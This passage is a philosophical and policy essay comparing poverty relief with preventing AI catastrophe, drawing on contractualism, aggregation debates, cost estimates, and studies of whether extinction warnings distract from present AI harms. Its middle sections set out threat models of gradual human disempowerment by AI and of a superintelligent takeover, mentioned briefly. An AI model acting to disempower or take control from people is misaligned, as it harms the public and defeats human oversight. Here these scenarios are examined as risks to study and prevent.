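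The threshold idea of harm does less to explain what would be wrong with humanity quietly dying out. On this view, bringing a deprived person into existence can harm that person, but having no children harms nobody who might have been born. A sufficientarian who relies on it can support preventing catastrophe for the sake of the living, but can't count the loss of future generations as a further reason.

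A weighted view can supply a reason to prefer survival, because it gives good lives some value. In the example, the million future people would have 19.84 million units of wellbeing between them, against 60,000 units of shortfall. Survival is better unless a unit of shortfall matters more than about 330 times as much as a unit of wellbeing. But the size of the future population can then dominate the calculation again, so a sufficientarian who adopts this view has to address the longtermist argument and the uncertain numbers it relies on.

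Timmer allows that sufficiency may be only one part of a theory of justice, so there can be other reasons to want humanity to continue. Someone might value art and science, or think that a world with people is better than one without. Those reasons could justify spending a great deal to prevent extinction, but they don't depend on giving priority to people who lack enough.

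## What can be justified to each person affected

Minimising shortfalls still means adding them up, so enough small shortfalls can outweigh one person's death. Some philosophers object to this adding. They ask whether we could justify a choice to each person it affects, and compare one person's loss with another's instead of comparing totals. On such a view, the number of people a catastrophe would kill may matter much less than how much we can reduce each person's risk.

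### Why some theories refuse to add

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can pull a lever to stop the train, but this will make all the passengers late. Most people think she must pull it, however many passengers there are. But if the man would lose 40 years of life and each passenger would lose ten minutes, adding up the lost time favours letting him die once there are more than 2.1 million passengers.

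Philosophers call adding up losses in this way aggregation. Those who reject it start from complaints, which are individuals' objections to a choice. The more a person stands to lose from the choice, the stronger their complaint. The man has a very strong complaint against letting the train run, and each passenger has a weak one against stopping it. Curran gives two reasons not to combine the weak complaints. Each passenger is only ten minutes late, so nobody experiences the total delay. It also seems disrespectful to the man to weigh such small losses against his life.

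Someone can accept that stopping the train causes more harm in total and still think the bystander must stop it. So showing that preventing catastrophe does the most good doesn't answer this objection.

Fully non-aggregative views compare complaints in pairs and satisfy the strongest. The best known is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to others, each of whom may object only on their own behalf. Scanlon still favors the greater number when complaints are equally strong, so on his view we should save two people from death rather than one.

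A strict ban on aggregation also has an awkward result, because it would require us to save one person from death rather than any number of people from quadriplegia. Partially aggregative views avoid this by adding up only the complaints that are close enough in strength to the strongest one. Ten people's quadriplegia can then outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

### Ten patients and 100 million people

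In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. He could instead fund AI security research that would halve the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people, where the risk is currently one in a million. The research would cut expected deaths from 100 to 50, saving five times as many lives in expectation as the treatment.

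The patients have much stronger complaints if we judge complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. Each patient gains a near-certainty of survival, while each of the 100 million gains one chance in two million. A non-aggregative view therefore favours the patients.

A partially aggregative view would favour the research if the 100 million small complaints were relevant, because 50 expected deaths outweigh ten. Curran tests whether they are relevant with an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A complaint is relevant only if the person who has it may refuse to bear that loss to spare someone else the larger one. For example, you may refuse to give up your legs to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to put up with a headache.

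To apply the test to risk, Curran describes Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. No cars are in sight, but there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him as he crosses. Most people think he must cross. If they are right, a tiny risk of death is no more relevant than a headache when weighed against a child's likely death, and the ten patients again take priority.

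### Why it matters that the deaths would come together

The ex post approach, which looks at outcomes instead of prospects, at first seems to favour the research. If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, Arthur could be confident that about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it. He could tell the ten patients that he let them die to save about 50 others.

But an AI catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Arthur's donation has a 99.99995% chance of saving nobody. Curran therefore treats the 100 million complaints separately and discounts each by that percentage, which makes them as weak ex post as they were ex ante.

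Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, makes the same distinction with smaller numbers. Suppose you can lower the risk of death by 0.001 for each of 1,000 people, which saves one life in expectation. If all of them are on one ship that might sink, the chance that you save anyone is 0.001. If each has a disease and their risks of dying are independent, the chance that you save at least one person is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Moreno thinks the risks from extinction and misaligned AI are like the risk of the ship sinking.

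Many people will find this the least convincing part of the argument. A passenger's own chance of survival is the same whether or not the other passengers' fates are tied to it, so it is odd for a theory concerned with individuals to give that passenger a weaker claim. Ex post sufficientarianism treats the two cases alike, as would the principle of Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, which Zameska discusses. Curran replies that an expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen, and Arthur has no reason to expect that his donation will save anyone.

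### From the thought experiment to real charities

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, applies similar reasoning to a donor with $1 million. The donor could fund GiveDirectly, which would give cash to about 1,000 very poor households, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would have a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. The households have the stronger individual claims. Heikkinen adds that coming into existence, if it benefits a person at all, plausibly benefits them less than escaping extreme poverty would. Trying to prevent extinction therefore offers each future person a very small chance of a moderate benefit.

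Greaves and MacAskill argue that high enough stakes outweigh ordinary moral limits on producing the best outcome. For instance, most people would lie to a murderer to save ten lives. Heikkinen replies that each person saved in such examples has a great deal to lose, and that we should not let someone die to prevent even an astronomical number of broken fingernails. This reply is good when the benefits are small and spread across the far future, but weaker when a catastrophe would kill people now alive, since each of them stands to lose their life.

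Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that contractualists should favor the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. It starts from the claim that they should prevent a few grave harms rather than many tiny ones, then applies the same reasoning to risks of harm. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Eliminating the risk to the 200 would save two lives in expectation, while eliminating Amy's would save half a life, but Rethink Priorities concludes that Amy's claim is probably stronger. The paper then argues that bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than extinction prevention reduces anyone's.

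That last step is easy to defend for future people, because any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist. A different sperm or egg would have produced someone else. The step is much harder to defend for living people. Rethink Priorities concedes that if the risk of extinction from AI is high enough, and we can reduce it by enough, even a contractualist should put preventing it ahead of fighting poverty. Moreno makes a similar exception.

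### What if a treaty cut the risk by a full point?

Suppose everyone alive faces a 5% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and a treaty would cut it to 4%. The table compares each person's gain from the treaty with people's gains from other options. It assumes that $5,500 of bednets protects 1,000 people and saves one of them. The figures for AI safety spending are the ones used in the earlier estimates of $360 and $12,500 per life saved.

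| Option | People who gain | Average cut in each person's risk of death |
|---|---:|---:|
| Treatment for Arthur's patients | 10 | almost 1 |
| Treaty | 8.3 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $5,500 of bednets | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $3 billion of AI safety, optimistic | 8.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion of AI safety, cautious | 8.3 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Arthur's AI research | 100 million | 1 in 2 million |

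Ex ante, the treaty gives each person a claim ten times as strong as the average bednet recipient's. Young children gain more than average from bednets, but they would have to gain ten times the average to have an equally strong claim. If such a treaty is available, the ex ante case for putting bednets first probably fails.

Rethink Priorities accepts that bednets may reduce each recipient's risk only slightly, but points out that they are very likely to make a difference to someone. That is an ex post consideration, whereas the rest of the argument is ex ante.

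Arthur's patients still have claims about 100 times as strong as anyone's claim to the treaty. A strict non-aggregationist would have to save the ten patients, even though the treaty saves 83 million lives in expectation. A partial aggregationist has to decide whether a 1-in-100 chance of death is relevant to a certain death. If cars killed one in 100 people who crossed Harry's road, he could surely refuse to cross, even to save the child, so a risk of that size passes Curran's test. The same reasoning casts doubt on the verdict about Amy, because each of the other 200 could refuse to take a 1% risk to save her.

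Curran offers the test only as a necessary condition, so passing it is not enough. Her ex post objection still applies, because the treaty has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

### A chance of death against a lost livelihood

Losing a livelihood is less bad than dying, so a worker's complaint is closer in strength to that of someone facing a small risk of death. Suppose the treaty slows the AI industry and costs a programmer her job. If people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, as in the earlier cost-benefit example, then at the same rate avoiding a 1-in-100 chance is worth $100,000. The comparison is rough, because few people could pay that much and the rate may change for larger risks. But it suggests that a 1% risk of death is about as serious as losing a year or two of an American salary.

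The risk is therefore relevant to her loss. Nobody has to take a one-in-a-hundred risk of death to save a stranger's job. A partial aggregationist can then add up 8.3 billion such complaints, which easily justify the treaty. A strict non-aggregationist might side with the programmer if she will never earn a similar wage again, but probably not if she finds work within a few months. The treaty also protects her own life, which weakens her complaint.

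In a country without unemployment benefits, losing a wage could leave a family without food or medicine. If that gives a child more than a 1% chance of dying, the child's claim is stronger than anyone's claim to the treaty. A government could often meet the child's claim by paying the family, without giving up the treaty.

The worker has the stronger claim when the cut in risk is much smaller. At the same rate, the one-in-two-million reduction from Arthur's research is worth $5 to each person. Nobody could reasonably refuse to bear such a small risk if doing so would save a stranger's livelihood.

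### Problems with judging by prospects

The ex ante approach has attractions, as a case that Heikkinen adapts from the philosopher Johann Frick shows. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine has a 1% chance of failing for each child. Another works for everyone except 10,000 identified children, whom it will kill. About 10,000 children die either way, but only with the second vaccine do we know in advance which ones. The ex ante approach explains why the first vaccine seems better, while the ex post approach offers no easy way to distinguish the two.

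However, the ex ante approach can require accepting many deaths to save one known person. Rüger (2020) discusses another of Frick's cases in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*. A mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers. The safety work would save two lives in expectation, but on this approach the trapped miner has the strongest claim. With 1,000 future workers it would save 20, and Frick admits that contractualism then "goes too far". He would also give some weight to the total loss of life.

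Heikkinen accepts a similar concession, and therefore stipulates that the AI donation has a higher expected value than a donation to GiveDirectly, but not overwhelmingly so. Longtermists believe it is overwhelmingly higher, so a contractualist who gives some weight to totals could still agree with them.

The ex ante approach can also make the answer depend on whether we know who would die. In Rüger's example, a villain will either kill one of 26 hostages or permanently injure the other 25, leaving each with a life 95% as good as before. If everyone knows that the one is called Zeta, her complaint is by far the strongest and we should save her. If nobody knows which hostage it is, killing the one gives each hostage a 1-in-26 chance of death, an expected loss of 3.8% of a good life, while injuring the other 25 gives each an expected loss of 4.8%. The ex ante approach then favours letting the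 villain kill the one, although only what people know has changed.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why society owes compensation to people whom a useful but risky practice harms. The objection also applies to automation. If a new AI system improves everyone's prospects, an ex ante contractualist has trouble explaining why the workers who lose their jobs to it should get any compensation.

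Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* finds problems with both approaches and proposes counting the harms people actually suffer as well as the risks they live under. John's *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014) concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

### Curran's replies and exceptions

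One objection to Curran is that the risk in Arthur's case is unrealistically low. She replies that the size of the reduction in risk matters, not the initial level of risk, and that we can rarely change the far future by much. She allows two exceptions. Some actions, such as leaving money in trust, might be very likely to benefit future people. And if future people face a very high risk, their complaints might deserve extra weight because they are so badly off.

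Another objection is that we should decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them for improbability, in which case 100 million complaints against death would all count. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that saves many passengers time but creates a tiny risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant. If we decided relevance first, the inhabitant's complaint against death would rule out the flight path, however small the risk.

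The hardest case for Curran's view comes from her own paper, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. She imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing everyone in a city of ten million. A government can either remove the danger or pay for one patient's treatment. Removing the danger saves 5,000 lives in expectation and seems obviously right. But contractualism favours the patient, because the deaths would come all together or not at all. If that verdict is wrong for a 0.05% risk, it is hard to defend for a treaty that cuts everyone's risk by twenty times as much.

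Curran suggests that a government could justify a whole programme of disaster prevention, because over many projects it can expect to save someone. If each project had an independent 0.05% chance of saving a city, about 2,400 projects would give a 70% chance of saving at least one. Partial aggregation could then justify the programme. But Curran notes that this reasoning could also justify a useless project if it were grouped with successful ones.

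On its own, this defence is of little use for AI catastrophe. If the total risk is 5%, even a programme that removed all of it would have a 95% chance of saving nobody. Curran also points out that many safeguards against disasters work reliably when a disaster strikes, and that one probably will strike over a long enough period. Nobody can yet say the same of AI safety research.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran leaves open whether to give up longtermism or the ban on aggregation. She suggests that there may be no moral theory that both supports saving the man on the track and lets us deal with catastrophic risks.

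### A donor's choice and a government's

A single donation to AI safety barely changes each person's risk. On the optimistic estimate, $3 billion of AI safety work cuts everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000. If each dollar does equal good, a donor's $5,500 cuts it by about 1 in 545 million. The same sum spent on bednets gives 1,000 people a 1-in-1,000 benefit each. Anyone who judges each donation separately by the strongest individual claim should therefore choose bednets.

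A government decides how to spend the whole $3 billion. If it compares spending that sum on AI safety with spending it on bednets, and bednets remain equally effective at that scale, the average claims are equally strong. The number of people affected can then break the tie in favour of AI safety. But if the AI safety programme removes only a tenth as much risk, the bednet recipients have the stronger claims. Thousands of donors could therefore each be right to choose bednets while a government spending the same total should choose AI safety, which is an awkward result for the theory.

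A government can also set its policy before anyone knows who will need help. Moreno argues that people who reject aggregation could still agree in advance to save the greater number, because that gives each of them the best chance of survival. Suppose Arthur's ten patients will come from the same country of 100 million, and nobody yet knows who will fall ill. Each citizen has a 1-in-10-million chance of being one of the ten. The AI research cuts each citizen's risk of death by 5 in 10 million, so everyone has reason to prefer a policy of funding it.

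That agreement requires people to be uncertain whether they would gain or lose from the policy. A family that is already hungry knows it would do better if the money went to food, so it has no reason to accept the policy. Moreno adds that the same method cannot justify sacrifices for future generations, because people alive today know they would be the ones making them.

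## How deprivation and catastrophe can cause each other

Even a hungry family has some reason to support spending on catastrophe prevention if deprivation and catastrophe each make the other more likely. Mass loss of income could weaken the institutions that keep a society safe, and a catastrophe would leave many of its survivors without food or medicine. If these effects are strong, money spent on preventing one harm also reduces the other.

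### When states and companies stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove that need in steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because rivals that do so have lower costs.
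2. Households have less to spend, so companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people need.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they gain less from having healthy, educated citizens.
4. AI takes over police and military work. Governments no longer depend on officers who might refuse an order, and they can stop protests before these become a threat.
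5. The companies that gain from automation use their wealth to block attempts to reverse it.
6. AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Rulers who rely on oil revenue have little financial reason to build schools or clinics, but they still need people to run the wells and the ministries. Rulers who rely on AI revenue would have even less reason, because AI could do those jobs too.

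There is little sign of the first two steps so far. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and AI appears to have displaced few workers, judging by employment data. There is better evidence for the third step, because some governments already depend on oil revenue instead of taxes. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

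People can therefore avoid poverty even when their government no longer needs their taxes, as long as they can still vote out or frighten their rulers. This makes the fourth step crucial, but it is also the most speculative, because no government has yet been able to do without human soldiers and police.

### Why paying people may not be enough

On this account, deprivation is more a symptom of lost power than a cause of it. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year until AI takes her job, and the government then pays her the same amount. She can still afford food and medicine, but she can no longer strike, and the government could stop paying her without losing any tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution makes people more dependent on the state at a time when it relies less on their work and taxes. They also describe a future in which people stay rich but no longer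 influence what happens, which they consider an enormous loss.

In *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State*, Ortiz (2026) fears that job losses will drain the taxes that pay for hospitals, schools and pensions. Taxing AI profits would solve that problem, but it would also make the government depend on AI companies instead of workers. A country could therefore need the tax to feed people and other protections to preserve their power over the government.

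Some of those protections act early in the chain. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends technology that keeps people economically useful and stronger democratic institutions. Governments could also require human control over the use of force, or give citizens shares in AI companies and make those shares hard for a later government to take away. But ownership may not be enough, since England's landowners were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

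*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the remedy late in the causal chain, where society manages how it adopts AI and makes sure people's needs are still met. That would prevent the worst deprivation but do less to restore bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind one that does not. They believe nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

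### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier victims of automation did. The European Union's labour protections may also soften job losses that would cause a crisis elsewhere, so a global and permanent loss of power seems less likely.

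This is a good reason to doubt that the six steps would follow one another smoothly, but it is only partly reassuring. The machine-breakers did not stop the looms for long, and a government with AI police might be harder to resist than one with human soldiers. Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict. So resistance might prevent a slow loss of power but still lead to violence, especially if governments leave displaced workers with nothing.

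### Many small harms and one shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another way deprivation can contribute to catastrophe. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI harms gradually weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the more familiar idea of a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

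In Kasirzadeh's fictional example, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of today's jobs by 2040, and governments have failed to fund an adequate basic income. Fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People who no longer believe official information do not cooperate with the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

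A simple model shows how relief could help. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a shock on that scale. A resilient society collapses after 1 in 100 shocks, and a weakened one after 1 in 10. Over 20 years, the chance of collapse is about 1% for the resilient society and 9.5% for the weakened one. If relief strengthened the weakened society so that 1 in 20 shocks destroyed it, the chance would fall to 4.9%. Halving the number of shocks, perhaps by protecting power stations from hackers, would reduce it by the same amount. Even someone who fully accepts the accumulative hypothesis therefore has to weigh relief against better security.

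Blackouts and financial crises spread through connected systems, so that part of the account has precedents. The evidence that a collapse would be permanent is much weaker. Critics point out that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, which suggests that connections can help a recovery as well as spread a crisis. Grey and Segerie note that other research judged a collapse without recovery possible but extremely unlikely. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an account of catastrophic risk than of existential risk.

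Governments could interrupt the process if they noticed it before the final shock. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of agencies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread between banks. Nobody yet knows which measurements would give reliable warning.

### How a catastrophe would reach its survivors

A catastrophe short of extinction would do much of its harm by cutting people off from basic needs. Without electricity, pumps stop supplying water and fuel, refrigerated medicine spoils, and shops cannot take card payments. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, households went without power for an average of 84 days before the end of the year. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) estimated from a household survey that 4,645 more people died in those months than normal,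 with a range of 793 to 8,498. It attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, but help would be much harder to get if several continents lost power together.

A longer failure would reduce harvests. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) models a worldwide loss of electricity and industry that leaves farmers without new fertiliser, pesticides or fuel. In the model, yields of the main crops fall by 15 to 37% in the first year, while farmers ration their stocks, and by 35 to 48% once those run out. Most African countries lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial products. A 40% smaller harvest could starve less than 40% of humanity if people ate some of the grain that now feeds animals, but they would have to transport that grain with little fuel.

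The poorest people could go hungry even where harvests did not fall. If food prices doubled, someone who lives on $3.00 a day and spends $1.80 of it on food would need $3.60 for the same meals. A catastrophe that began in rich countries' computer systems could therefore cause hunger among people who had never used AI.

### What the official warnings support

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to attack organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the main US cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in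 AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but the incidents in the warnings are mostly breaches and thefts of data, not blackouts or food shortages. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but probably will not change their goals. A criminal gang that wants a ransom has little to gain from a continent-wide blackout, though a country at war might benefit from one. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Ordinary precautions such as prompt software updates and manual backup controls could therefore keep attacks from causing blackouts or food shortages, without any breakthrough in AI safety.

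Someone who cares only about hunger can roughly estimate how much these precautions are worth. Suppose there is a 1% chance over the next decade of an attack that leaves 500 million people without enough food for a year. The expected toll is five million person-years of hunger. If today's 645 million hungry people stayed hungry for the whole decade, the total would be 6.45 billion person-years, more than a thousand times as much. Telangana's free rice costs about $50 per person a year, so on these assumptions eliminating the risk would be worth up to $250 million, the cost of five million person-years of rice. The figure would be higher if the attack also killed people or if its effects lasted longer.

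### Counting the indirect effect of relief

To rank relief against prevention, a donor can add its direct benefit to its effect on the chance of catastrophe:

$$\text{value of relief} = D + \Delta p \times S$$

Here $D$ is the direct benefit, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, and $S$ is what the catastrophe would destroy. Suppose a donor has $3 billion and counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive. A health programme that saves a life for every $4,500 would save about 667,000 people directly. For the table, suppose also that spending the same money on AI safety would remove 1% of the risk.

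| Baseline risk of AI catastrophe | Cut in risk from AI safety | Cut relief needs to do as much good |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.092 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.042 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.38% | 0.0038 | none |

At a baseline risk of 10%, relief would have to be 92% as effective as AI safety work at preventing catastrophe. That seems unlikely for $3 billion spent on health or paid to American workers, which is about $9 per American. At 1%, relief would need to be only a fifth as effective, so even a modest indirect benefit could make relief the better choice. At 0.38%, relief does more good even without any indirect benefit. For a longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people, the direct benefit hardly counts, and relief would have to reduce the risk by almost exactly as much as AI safety work does.

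The indirect effect could also be harmful. If payments to displaced workers reduced their opposition to automation, companies might replace people faster. If that raised catastrophic risk by 0.01 percentage points, it would cause 830,000 deaths in expectation, more than the health programme prevents.

### A suspicious coincidence

If someone who has supported poverty relief for years becomes convinced that preventing catastrophe matters most, and then concludes that poverty relief is also the best way to prevent it, they may be looking for a reason not to change their plans. Projects that do well on one goal often do fairly well on another, but the same project is rarely the best at both. If there are 100 projects and their performance on the two goals is unrelated, the best project for one goal has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best for the other. A correlation raises that chance, but only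 a very strong one would make it likely.

The supporter may be biased and still be right, but the possible bias is a good reason to check whether they compared relief with direct prevention or stopped as soon as they found an indirect benefit, and whether their new belief changed the kind of relief they favour. Bednets are among the cheapest ways to save lives, but they have little effect on whether the American or Chinese government still needs its citizens. Someone who took gradual disempowerment seriously would probably move money towards voting rights, unions or public ownership of AI.

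One reply is that the coincidence is less surprising when there are few options and the same mechanism drives both harms. A government responding to mass unemployment may have only a handful of realistic policies, and one that protects both incomes and bargaining power could be the best at reducing both harms. This reply works for some economic policies but not for poverty relief in general.

A supporter can also make the weaker claim that relief is worth funding for its own sake and happens to reduce the risk a little. That claim isn't suspicious, and it can still affect decisions. Suppose two schemes cost the same and would keep the same number of people out of poverty, one through monthly payments and the other through shares in AI companies. If the second scheme also lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.0001 percentage points, it would save another 8,300 lives in expectation.

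## Whether the two compete for attention, money and policy

A project that relieves poverty well is rarely the best one for preventing catastrophe, so the two goals often need separate budgets, staff and laws. Many critics think warnings about extinction have drawn money and attention away from harms AI is already causing.

### The distraction claim

In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that making extinction a global priority would leave less lawmaking, research and public attention for problems such as AI's effect on workers. They reason that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They would keep some research on extinction from AI, but they compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, on which humanity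 spends little because other dangers are more pressing.

The medical ethics paper *AI and the falling sky* (2024) says that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate. It still recommends taking extinction seriously alongside present harms.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present harms and work on long-term risk could complement each other. They argue that this no longer holds when priorities are set by longtermist calculations, because no present harm can match the numbers those calculations produce. This is a good objection to basing a budget on such calculations, but not to using estimates that count only people now alive.

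In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary argues that longtermism diverts attention from current misery and leaves the political and economic causes of that misery unexamined. Crary makes a similar complaint about effective altruism, the movement that popularised giving to the most cost-effective charities. Moving a donation from AI safety to bednets would therefore not answer the objection.

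Much of the debate concerns surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, which are serious but often leave people with enough to live on. If researchers proved that extinction warnings had delayed a privacy law, they would still know little about whether those warnings had deprived anyone of food or medicine.

### Do people worry less about other harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely those harms were, or how much they would matter.

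On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests. People still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

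One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose slightly, so the earlier drop may have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But a person can rate two dangers as equally serious, while a government that spends money on one has less to spend on the other. Reading five headlines is also different from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

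Experts' concerns are spread widely too. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 AI risk areas that worried them most for the period to 2030. If their choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each area. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each got 21.6%.

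### Where the money has gone

A warning can redirect a lot of money without changing public opinion if it persuades the few people who control large funds. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a priority after informal talks with researchers and investors. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky said that an open letter and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had helped change his mind. Survey experiments on the public would not detect an effect like this.

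Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 total of $336 million in Open Philanthropy funding for AI safety research. At Telangana's cost of about $160 per household, that would buy a year's free rice for 2.1 million households, but it is less than a quarter of what Telangana alone spends on free rice each year. Redirecting all of it could help millions of people but would hardly change the world's total spending on basic needs. There is also no good reason to assume that the donors would otherwise have spent it on food.

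Funding for work on present harms also continued after extinction warnings became prominent in spring 2023. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work. Coefficient Giving's budgets for GiveWell's programmes and for AI have grown together, although either could have grown faster without the other.

The two would compete much more for money if governments spent what some economists recommend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the usual value of about $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that value could justify spending 5% of national output annually if the spending worked well enough. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In an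 economy of $30 trillion, 1% is $300 billion a year, nearly 900 times Open Philanthropy's $336 million. A government would have to find that money through taxes, borrowing or cuts, which could include cuts to food and health programmes.

### Laws and parliamentary time

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction claim into steps. According to the claim, talk of extinction fuels investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future systems, all of which keeps governments from dealing with present harms.

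Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the causal links. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as larger dangers. In 2024, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Google searches for AI ethics topics held steady or grew. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check these examples.

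The examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how many more laws would have passed without the extinction debate. Some evidence suggests that the two do compete. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally focuses on global dangers. Müller and Spielkamp point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that funders gained access to a lawmaker, but not that he dropped other issues as a result.

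Suppose a committee used to hear nine bills on present harms and one on catastrophe, and now hears seven and three. Bills on catastrophe have displaced two on present harms. If publicity about extinction instead persuades the committee to hear 12 bills, it can add two on catastrophe and still hear all nine on present harms. A survey of voters cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers would need committee records from before and after the publicity, and a comparison with legislatures that gave it less attention.

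### Policies that serve both aims

People who disagree about how fast AI will change the world still support some of the same rules. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) endorses openness from developers, independent audits, and limits on AI's control of critical systems.

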